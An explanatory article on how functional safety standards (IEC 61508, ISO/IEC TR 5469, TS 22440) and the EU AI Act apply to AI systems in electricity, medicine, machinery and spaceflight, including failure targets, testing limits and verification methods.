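# Safety requirements for AI in energy, healthcare, manufacturing and space

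## What safety means for AI in regulated industries

Electricity supply, medicine, manufacturing and spaceflight all depend on software whose errors can injure people or cut off an essential service. Each industry has its own rules for showing that such software is safe. Most of these rules predate today's artificial intelligence (AI) and were designed for programs that engineers write line by line from a specification.

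Most AI systems are now built through machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns in this way to predict text, and people use it to answer questions, write code or plan actions. Safety engineers normally check a product against its specification, but there may be no complete specification for behaviour that a model has learned from data.

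The main international guidance on this problem is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469. Its advice is not binding. According to the report, mature safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some forbid it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, advises against AI in all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels (grades of how rarely a safety function may fail). This is because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test, as *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains.

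### The vocabulary of a machine guard

A power press stamps parts out of sheet metal with a ram that comes down hard enough to crush a hand. *General Requirements*, a page from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, lists crushed hands and severed fingers among typical machine injuries.

TR 5469 takes its definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving ram of a press. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same ram poses a high risk to a worker who feeds the press by hand all day and almost none to someone walking past. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe press can still hurt somebody, but people accept the remaining risk given what engineers currently know how to do.

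IEC 61508 ranks ways of reducing risk by priority. The designer should first try to make the machine itself harmless, for example by making an opening too narrow for a hand. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for the user, such as a warning label, comes last. TR 5469 deals only with guards and protective devices.

OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* describes several kinds of guard. A fixed guard, such as a metal sheet bolted over the opening, has no moving parts that can fail, and OSHA usually prefers it for its simplicity. But workers need to clear jams, so many machines have an interlocked guard instead. On a press, opening this guard cuts the power and stops the ram, and the press cannot start again until the guard is back in place. Closing the guard should not by itself restart the press.

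The interlock's safety function is to bring the press to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. Here the event is a hand reaching in while the ram moves, and the safe state is a stopped press. Functional safety is the part of the press's overall safety that depends on the interlock and its controls working when needed. Timing is part of the safety function. OSHA calls for the machine to stop before the worker can reach the danger area, so an interlock that stops the ram half a second after the hand arrives has failed, even if every component met its specifications.

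Interlocks can fail in two ways. A spring in the switch can snap, which is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate how often this happens. The designer may also have made a mistake in the logic, so that closing the guard restarts the press. Every press of that model then has the same flaw until someone changes the design. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, and safety engineers came to worry about it more as software replaced relays and switches. Machine learning adds another source of systematic failure, the training data. If a hand detector's training data included no pictures of gloved hands, the detector may miss them in every factory that installs it.

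Verification means checking whether the product meets its specification, for example whether a switch cuts the power within the specified time. Validation means checking whether the finished product does its job where people will use it, so someone has to try the stop on the shop floor, with the real press and the real material. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reprints TR 5469 unchanged as an Indian standard, compares a safety stop with a camera system that detects people. To validate the stop, engineers repeat it on site and show statistically that the measurements stay within a set limit. To verify that the camera system detects people, they need a large database of test images, and they calculate its size from the failure rate they have to meet. Unlike a guard, which is either open or closed, a person in a camera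 image may be crouching or half hidden behind a pallet, and no one can list all the possibilities in advance.

### Reliability and cybersecurity are different things

According to *Safety*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, reliability concerns whether a system performs its intended function, and safety concerns whether it causes unintended harm. A press with no guard that runs for ten years without a fault is reliable but dangerous. An interlock that trips for no reason twenty times a shift makes a press unreliable, though still nominally safe. The press may not stay safe for long, because workers under pressure have good reason to disable the interlock, and OSHA lists among the drawbacks of interlocks that they "may be easy to disengage".

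Reliability and safety are different, though people new to the field tend to confuse them when they read accuracy figures for AI. A model that gives the right answer 99 times in 100 is fairly reliable, but whether it is safe depends on which cases it gets wrong and what happens as a result. The distinction is harder to draw in electricity supply, where the grid has to keep working to be safe because a long power cut is itself a harm.

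Safety is also distinct from cybersecurity, though sources distinguish the two differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) does so by intention, defining safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several allied countries do so by what needs protecting. Their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, covers the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. In this guidance, safety always means physical safety, while security means keeping information and systems confidential, intact and available.

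For the press, the agencies' version is more practical. Suppose an intruder rewrites the control program so that it ignores the guard switch. The break-in is a security failure, and the resulting injury is a safety failure. The injury is the same whether an intruder or a programmer's mistake caused it, and a mechanical block under the ram would prevent it in either case. Engineers therefore have to analyse security and safety together, but good security cannot replace a safety function, because even a perfectly protected controller will carry out a wrong rule in its program.

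### Three roles for AI

How much an AI error matters depends on where the AI sits in relation to the safety function. TR 5469 distinguishes three roles.

AI can be part of the safety function itself. For example, an industrial robot might rely on a camera and a neural network (a common type of machine-learning model), instead of a guard, to detect people and stop the robot when someone comes too close. If the network misses a person and no other protection exists, the robot keeps moving. The safety function must not fail, but here it depends on a learned model, and it is difficult to prove what such a model will do.

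AI can also control the equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from the result. Suppose an AI controller sets a machine's speed to maximize hourly output. A separate program with no AI in it calculates the acceptable range for the current conditions and limits any command to that range. The AI may choose poor speeds and waste material, but nobody gets hurt as long as the range is right and the limiting program works. Engineers can test that program with methods they already trust. If the limits are too tight, however, they determine the machine's speed and the AI adds nothing.

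Finally, engineers can use AI to design a safety function without putting any AI in the product. A language model might draft the control code for the press's interlock, which engineers would review and test before installing. TR 5469 also mentions studying a trained model, extracting what it has learned and rewriting that knowledge as ordinary software. In either case, the danger is that reviewers miss a mistake and it becomes a permanent part of the machine.

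The report refines these roles into usage levels. Level A covers AI in the safety-related system, and level B covers AI used only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have separated the two so that the AI has no effect on the safety function. A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are yet known for Class III. In the table reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, Class III has an accepted route to approval only at level D. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in service. Deep neural networks, which include today's language models, will mostly fall into Class II or III.

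A recent design shows how much the choice of level can matter. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) studied the fuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen, which is invisible, odourless and flammable at concentrations from 4% in air. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration, and a full physical simulation of a leak takes hours. The researchers' AI estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, then forecasts within seconds where the gas will spread, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Operators can use the forecast to act early, but if the concentration reaches the flammable limit, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of what the AI has predicted. In tests, the estimated leak rate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average. The test data came from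 experiments in an open-ended channel, because the researchers knew of no public data from a ship.

They place their system at level D because the shutdown is independent of it, but that looks too lenient. The forecast is meant to let operators prevent a shutdown, which is costly and disruptive, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A good forecast would make shutdowns rarer, and a falsely reassuring one could make them more frequent. The shutdown protects the crew whichever level applies, but at level C the operator could not let the model keep learning in service.

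Disputes of this kind will be easier to settle once there is a standard. ISO and IEC are preparing one, TS 22440, in three parts. The *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part, published by the British standards body BSI, keeps the same three roles but widens the last to include using AI to verify safety functions as well as to design them. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still found only guidelines and a standard under development.

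### The safeguards that language models bring with them

Language models used in these industries come with safeguards developed elsewhere. Safety training adjusts a model to refuse harmful requests. An output filter is a separate check that blocks or flags an answer before anyone acts on it. Retrieval grounding gives the model approved documents and requires it to base its answer on them. In red teaming, testers attack the model to provoke bad behaviour before users encounter it. Human approval requires a person to agree before the model's answer takes effect.

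Developers designed most of these protections against misuse and offensive content. According to an update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that a malicious user might use the models to help create biological weapons.

Suppose a maintenance technician asks a model for the maximum pressure in a pipe, and it answers 16 bar when the manual gives 6. The technician has no bad intentions, and nothing in the question calls for a refusal. A filter for abuse or weapons instructions will let the answer through, and testers who focused on malicious prompts may never have tried such a routine question. Retrieval grounding addresses the problem more directly, provided that the model has the right manual and uses the right line. Human approval helps if the person approving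 knows the figure or looks it up.

Regulated industries have to guard against ordinary wrong answers from AI as well as malicious users. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI can make up plausible but false information, and conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They say companies mostly use language models in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and use simpler predictive models closer to the machines.

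### Four sectors compared

The press is an easy case in one respect, because it is safe once it stops. Switching off a power grid does not protect its customers, and a spacecraft halfway through a landing cannot pause. The sectors also differ in who must be convinced that a system is safe and in how quickly the system must react. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Sector | Typical harm | Who approves the system | Time available to respond | Does a safe state exist? |
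|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Blackout, damaged equipment, release of radiation from a nuclear plant | A nuclear regulator for reactors; for the grid, mostly the operator itself, under reliability rules | About a tenth of a second to disconnect a faulty line; seconds to minutes to balance supply and demand | For a single line, yes; for a reactor, shutdown with continued cooling; for the grid as a whole, no |
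| Medicine | Missed or wrong diagnosis, wrong dose, failure of life support | In the US, the Food and Drug Administration; in the EU, an independent body for most AI devices | Less than a heartbeat for a pacemaker; minutes to days for reading a scan | Usually for software that only advises, since the clinician can work without it; often not for life support |
| Manufacturing | Crushed or severed fingers, hands and arms | In the EU, the manufacturer for most machines and an independent body for some; in the US, generally no government approval before sale, but employers must meet workplace safety rules | Milliseconds to about a second | Usually: the stopped machine |
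| Spaceflight | Loss of the spacecraft or its mission, death of the crew | Usually the agency or company that runs the mission; governments license commercial launches | Fractions of a second during a landing; hours or days in quiet flight | Often in quiet flight, in a low-activity "safe mode"; not during a landing |

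## Setting a failure target and proving that it is met

Engineers decide how often a safety function may fail before they choose the technology for it. The target depends on the hazard, so protection against an explosion gets a stricter target than protection against a minor burn. Proving that a product meets its target is harder than setting the target, especially when the product uses machine learning.

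### From a hazard to a number

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway, uses a pressurised tank as a worked example. About once a year, the tank's outlet valve closes when it should stay open, and pressure builds. If nothing relieves the pressure, the tank may explode.

Analysts consider how severe the harm would be and who would be exposed, since the same explosion does less harm on an empty site than beside an occupied control room. They then compare the risk with what the authorities, the company or society will tolerate. In the example, the limit is one overpressure event in 1,000 years. Without protection there would be one a year, so protection has to make them 1,000 times rarer. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten provides a factor of 10. An electronic shutdown has to provide the remaining factor of 100, so it may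 fail in at most one emergency in 100. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the valve and the shutdown fail independently.

Someone has to decide how often a failure is tolerable. Offshore oil and gas companies often accept losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. As Lundteigen acknowledges, any such limit implies that some deaths or injuries are acceptable.

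The tank's everyday control system may also help to prevent overpressure, but analysts never credit it with reducing the risk by more than a factor of 10. A higher figure would imply that it is as reliable as a safety function, which it was not designed to be. The same limit would apply to an AI controller in that role, however well it performed in trials.

IEC 61508 sorts the targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that has to act less than once a year gets a failure limit per emergency, and one that acts more often gets a failure limit per hour. The limits below come from Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company.

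| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure per emergency (less than one a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The tank's shutdown, at one failure in 100, falls on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level.

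The hourly limits are far more demanding than the accuracy figures AI developers usually publish. Suppose a camera system guards a power press, and a hand enters the danger area once an hour. A detector that misses one hand in 1,000 fails dangerously 10⁻³ times an hour, which is 100 times too often even for SIL 1. To meet SIL 2, it would have to miss fewer than one hand in a million.

A failure rate also leaves out systematic failures, since engineers have no figure for how often a programmer will misread a specification. Each SIL therefore includes requirements for how developers work. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated checks for error-prone features of a programming language at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but makes no recommendation about these checks at the lower levels.

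### How medicine, space and the grid set their targets

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard that has no table of failure rates. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each possible harm and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It may weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit, which a manufacturer of industrial presses cannot do.

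IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, requires developers to assume that the software will fail and work out what could then happen to the patient, rather than estimate how likely a fault is. Software that cannot cause injury is class A, software that could cause a minor injury is class B, and software that could cause death or serious injury is class C. Higher classes require more design documents and tests. Protection outside the software can lower its class, as when separate hardware limits the dose from an infusion pump.

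European space projects also classify software by the consequences of failure. Software whose failure could contribute to a death is in category A, and software whose failure could end the mission is in category B. Categories C and D cover major and minor damage to the mission. Only category A requires developers to show by testing that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

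Grid operators use a rule known as N-1, which requires the supply to survive the loss of any one major element, such as a power line, transformer or generator, however unlikely that loss is. The rule is unusually convenient for AI because the list of elements is finite. If an AI proposes a schedule for the power plants, the operator can simulate each loss in turn and reject the schedule if any of them would cut off customers. The operator doesn't need to know how the AI produced the schedule. The rule does not cover a software fault that disables many elements at once.

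### Why testing rarely proves the target

The obvious way to prove a failure rate is to run the system and count failures. Suppose the system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it then runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

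e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 2.996/λ, or about 3/λ.

The upper limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours. The test therefore has to last three million hours, or about 342 years, without a dangerous failure. Each further level multiplies the time by ten, so SIL 3 needs about 3,400 years. If one failure occurs, the SIL 2 test grows to about 4.7 million hours. Repairing the fault restarts the count, because the repaired software is a new version.

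A thousand identical machines could collect three million hours in 125 days, but people would be working beside machines not yet shown to be safe. Simulation avoids this danger, and a thousand computers running at ten times real speed would need less than two weeks. The result is only as reliable as the simulator, and TR 5469 advises developers to verify and validate the simulator too, partly by comparing it with physical tests.

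The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the test conditions represent real use. Both assumptions can easily fail for learned models. A model can get worse as its surroundings drift away from its training data, and three million hours of testing a hand detector on bare hands would provide almost no evidence of how it handles gloves. Testers can include rare but dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, as TR 5469 suggests. To calculate a failure rate from such a test, they then have to know how common those situations really are.

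Functions that seldom act are easier to test. The tank's shutdown is allowed one failure in 100 emergencies. By the same reasoning, showing that it meets this limit would take about 300 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure, which a test team could run in weeks. Even SIL 3 would take only about 3,000. The simulated emergencies would have to vary as real ones do, since repeating the same one 300 times tests only one case.

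### Why evidence about code says little about a learned model

Proving by testing alone that software meets a very low failure target can take centuries, so safety standards rely heavily on evidence about how developers wrote it. Reviewers read the code, coverage measurements show how much of it the tests have run, and traceability links connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

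A neural network undermines all of this. It consists of a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, together with thousands to billions of learned parameters. Reviewers can check the program in the usual way, and TR 5469 treats such code as ordinary software. But the network's behaviour depends on the parameters, and reviewers can learn very little about that behaviour by reading them.

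Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests have run, can be misleading for neural networks. A conventional controller contains branches, such as an instruction to close a valve if the pressure exceeds 10 bar, and a test that never exceeds 10 bar leaves that branch unused. Neural networks typically have no such branches, so a single photograph of an empty floor may run every line of the program, giving 100% coverage without testing whether the network can detect a person.

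Traceability fails because the requirement is hard to write and people cannot locate the part of the model that fulfils it. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, including someone in a wheelchair. Adding wheelchair pictures to the training data may also change how the model recognises cyclists, since it uses the same parameters for both.

Engineers can set a more precise requirement for an AI component when its task is narrower. TR 5469 describes a warehouse vehicle on which a neural network only estimates the distance to whatever appears at each point in a camera image. Ordinary code then decides whether something is too close. Engineers can specify how much error is acceptable in a distance estimate and check the estimate against a measurement, regardless of the technology that produced the estimate.

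### Evidence that suits learned models

For learned models, much of the work involves checking the data rather than the code. TR 5469 advises developers to check that the test data cover each hazard in all its reasonable variations, with enough examples of each, and that the model's answer stays stable when the input changes slightly. Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. If images differ in ten respects, such as lighting, clothing and posture, with four options for each, there are more than a million combinations. Developers can instead cover every pair of options, such as dim light with a crouching person. There are only 720 pairs, and each image covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images can be enough. These images may still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, and for the most serious risks TR 5469 suggests considering combinations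 of three.

**Bounding the input range.** Engineers can also restrict the situations in which the model may operate. This works well for a model with three sensor readings. If each reading has 100 possible values, a computer can test all million combinations. Images have too many combinations to test, since the number of possible 100 by 100 pixel greyscale images has more than 24,000 digits. Checking that every pixel is within its normal range doesn't solve the problem, because a picture of an unfamiliar scene also passes. Text has the same problem, since an unfamiliar question may consist entirely of familiar words.

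**Formal verification.** Even the model with three sensors could give a wrong output for sensor values between those the engineers tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a range, for example that the model never signals the valve to open while the pressure is above 10 bar.

The method is easiest to follow for networks made of units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any given pattern of units that output zero, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits.

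Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. Suppose two units both pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the difference between them. The true output is always 0. A verifier that bounds each unit separately calculates that the difference lies between −1 and 1, which is too wide a range to prove that the output stays below 0.5. If it splits the input range into quarters, the upper bound on the difference in each quarter is 0.25, and the proof succeeds after four calculations. In a network with many inputs and layers, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

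In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to an experimental collision avoidance system for drones. The system used 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also found inputs that caused violations of some other rules. Some proofs took many hours.

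Verifiers have since become much faster, and an annual competition called VNN-COMP compares them. In 2022 its problems included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but verifiers had to check only small changes to individual photographs. Such a proof shows that the classifier will still label one picture of a pallet correctly when a few pixels change, but it does not cover any other picture. The 2023 problems included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these had only two or three layers. The size of network that engineers can verify therefore depends on how broad the guarantee is, and broad guarantees remain easiest for small networks with few inputs. Language models are also harder to verify because hardly anyone could state in mathematical terms which of their answers would be unsafe.

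**Calibrated uncertainty.** Some models output a confidence score with each answer, so the system can hand doubtful cases to a person or a simpler controller. This is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, sometimes after only a slight change to the input.

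Calibration at the level that safety requires is also hard to verify because it takes so many tests. To confirm that answers above some confidence threshold are wrong less than once in 10,000 times, testers need about 30,000 such answers without an error, and they need to know the correct answer in every case. Checking this many answers is feasible for a model that sorts images into two groups but laborious for one that writes paragraphs. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to run several versions of a model and measure how much they disagree. This multiplies the computing time, which again favours small models.

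**Redundancy.** If two detectors each miss one hand in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one hand in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as gloves missing from both sets of training data, both will miss at least one hand in 10,000, so adding the second detector reduces misses by a factor of at most ten instead of 1,000.

Even people who work separately often make the same errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To make AI models differ, TR 5469 suggests separate teams, separate training data and labelling rules, and different sensors. A manufacturer can do that for two small detectors. It would be much harder to make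 two large language models differ, because developers train them on overlapping collections of public text.

None of these methods is sufficient alone for a complex model, so developers usually combine them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. TR 5469 also describes runtime monitors, which check a model while it operates. It recommends an architecture that stays safe when a component fails, rather than efforts to improve only the AI.

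### What the standards allow

Experts disagree about how strictly the current IEC 61508, published in 2010, treats AI. Lundteigen says it does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, describes part 3 of the standard, which covers software, as neutral about AI at SIL 1 and listing it as "not recommended" at higher levels. This milder reading is closer to the text, since Lundteigen also says developers may use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it. The entry in the standard's table is also narrower than either reading suggests, because it concerns AI for correcting faults.

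In practice the difference may be small. Lundteigen lists properties that the standard expects of safety software and that AI makes hard to achieve, including a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. To justify a neural network at SIL 2, a developer has to convince an assessor on each of them.

A third edition will address AI directly. The draft scope of its first part appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It uses the technology classes from TR 5469 and covers Class I, for which existing methods suffice, and Class II, provided that developers meet the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not mention Class III, for which no adequate methods are known.

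TS 22440 is more than a revision of TR 5469, which contains only advice. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use with functional safety standards, while part 2 will give guidance. According to BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series in a joint working group.

Neither document is finished, as far as public records show. IEC registered the final draft of the third edition's software part on 1 June 2026 and planned to circulate it on 24 August. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the work, lists early 2027 as the edition's expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page. ISO/IEC registered parts 1 and 2 of TS 22440 as projects in May 2024, and no later stage is on record for either. Part 3 had reached the committee draft stage by April 2026.

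The work has taken longer than its participants expected. In the summary of a conference talk, the certification company exida suggests that crucial methods may still be undiscovered. If the third edition comes out before TS 22440, it will allow Class II models on condition that they meet requirements that are still unpublished.

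## How the law decides which AI systems need safety approval

Engineering standards describe how to show that a system is safe, but the law determines which systems must pass an assessment before anyone may sell or use them. In the European Union, this depends largely on whether a system counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in all industries. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and robust. Either the developer or an independent body, depending on the product, must also carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. The Act does not impose these duties on developers of other AI systems.

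### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk based on EU product laws. Annex I lists these laws, which cover products such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a safety component of one of these products or the product itself, and the product law requires an independent assessment.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas, including recruitment, policing and border control. Electricity falls under the critical infrastructure area, which covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

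Both routes rely on the term "safety component". Under the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. A camera system that detects people near an industrial robot and stops the robot qualifies because its purpose is safety. An AI that tunes a household gas boiler for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it still qualifies if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. An AI that only learns a household's preferred heating times does not qualify, because its mistakes lead to cold rooms or higher bills.

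Developers have much more control over the result of the purpose test, which depends on what they write in their manuals and sales material. Rewording the manual does not change the result of the failure test, because that test is based on how the product works.

The condition about independent assessment can cover products that manufacturers are allowed to assess themselves. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting a legal requirement. The European Commission still counts AI safety components in these products as high-risk. The manufacturer may still do its own assessment, but only if it also follows harmonised standards, or official substitutes, for every AI requirement in the Act. No manufacturer could do that with the standards available today. European Parliament Research's *AI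 Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still under development.

Annex III, unlike Annex I, has an exemption for systems whose developer declares that they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only sort documents into folders. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does far more than sort documents.

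### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before its high-risk rules had taken effect. The rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The rules were delayed mainly because the standards were late, after the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

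The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component because lawmakers feared that the old wording would make too many systems high-risk. Under the new text, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component. The next paragraph of the law makes an exception for such systems if their failure would endanger health and safety, in which case they are safety components. The failure test therefore still applies, and the classification in the boiler example should stay the same.

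The rules for machinery changed more, because the European Parliament and Council moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, the Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but the requirements have to come from the product law. The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect most of the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, quality management and reporting serious incidents. Manufacturers will then have one law to follow instead of two, though the text of the new requirements is not yet public.

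### How the draft guidelines treat electricity

The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, two months before the amendment. Together, the conditions they set for the grid are narrower than the Act's definition of a safety component.

The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by preventing or limiting physical harm to people or damage to property. An AI that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions would qualify. The European Commission excludes tools that only inform, support or optimise, and those that serve only cybersecurity.

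The rules apply only if the company using the AI is a "critical entity", meaning that a member state has designated it under an EU directive on the resilience of essential services. McCann FitzGerald points out that the same system falls outside the rules if a company without this status uses it. Companies do not have to disclose their designation, so a supplier may not know whether its customer has one. The Commission replies that suppliers can choose to comply anyway, and that customers can demand compliance in the contract without giving the reason.

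Whoever classifies the system should consider whether a backup would prevent the harm if the AI failed. The Commission does not explain how reliable the backup has to be, or whether having one is enough to decide the classification. IEC 61508 would require a failure limit for the backup.

Annex III does not cover safety components used in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and laws govern nuclear safety. It could still cover AI in the electrical part of a nuclear plant, such as the equipment that connects the plant to the grid.

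These conditions are hard to apply consistently, as two of the Commission's own examples show. In the first, an AI detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk. In the second, an AI detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can switch loads in time, and the Commission does not classify it as high-risk. In both cases, a person decides what to do about the anomaly. The Commission's reason for treating them differently is that the warning is only one of several precautions and is not essential for safe operation. But it does not say that the first system is essential either, and a supplier could probably describe the same product in both ways.

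The Commission's draft excludes an AI that flags anomalies for a human operator to check, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". But the draft also says that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list.

The Commission also argues, correctly, that a false warning would not cause an outage, but a missed warning is more dangerous, particularly once operators have come to rely on the system. The draft's chapter on products lists missed detections among the failures that developers have to consider. In August 2003, a software fault silenced a conventional alarm system in an Ohio control room. The operators did not realise they had stopped receiving warnings, and the resulting blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarms had no direct protective function, so under the draft's reasoning an AI doing the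 same job might well not be classed as high-risk.

Grid operators have to keep electricity supply and demand equal, and an AI can forecast the imbalance for each 15-minute interval. The European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the operator and the companies that trade electricity, affect grid stability and disrupt the supply. It still does not classify the system as high-risk, citing the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". Yet in its examples for water, the Commission classifies as high-risk an AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, which also only makes predictions.

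The draft is just as confusing about predictive maintenance. Its list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, but its examples exclude predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines because other safeguards exist.

Much of this confusion arises because the electricity chapter leaves out half of the legal definition of a safety component. It counts AI in infrastructure only if the AI performs one of six protective functions, but the Act also includes AI whose failure would endanger people. As a result, an efficiency program in a household boiler can be high-risk while a forecast that affects a whole country's power supply is not.

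The July amendment makes the omission harder to defend, because it states the failure test in a separate paragraph that applies to the whole Act. People depend on electricity for heating and medical equipment, so a court could decide that a long blackout endangers health and that a forecast able to cause one is therefore a safety component. The guidelines would not prevent this because, as the European Commission acknowledges, they are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

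No final version has appeared yet. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of 2026. The draft appeared more than three months after its original February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), so the final version could easily be late too. It will at least have to take account of the new definition and the move of machinery to Section B. It is unclear whether the Commission will also change the electricity examples.

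### Where each sector ends up

| Sector | When AI is high-risk under EU law | Who assesses it | When the AI requirements apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | When the device law requires an independent assessment, as it does for most diagnostic software | An independent body | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | When it is a safety component, or itself a machine, of a type subject to stricter assessment | An independent body, or in some cases the manufacturer | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
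| Electricity grid | When it directly protects infrastructure run by a critical entity, according to the draft | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Nuclear safety | Not covered by Annex III | The national nuclear regulator, under nuclear law | No date in the AI Act |
| Spaceflight | No category for spacecraft | Usually the agency or company that runs the mission | No date in the AI Act |

The rules are strictest in medicine because diagnostic software is usually a product in its own right, so it can be high-risk without being a safety component of something else. EU device law requires an independent assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, which makes that software high-risk. An AI system that only advises a radiologist therefore has to meet the full set of requirements, while one that only advises a grid controller usually doesn't have to meet any of them.

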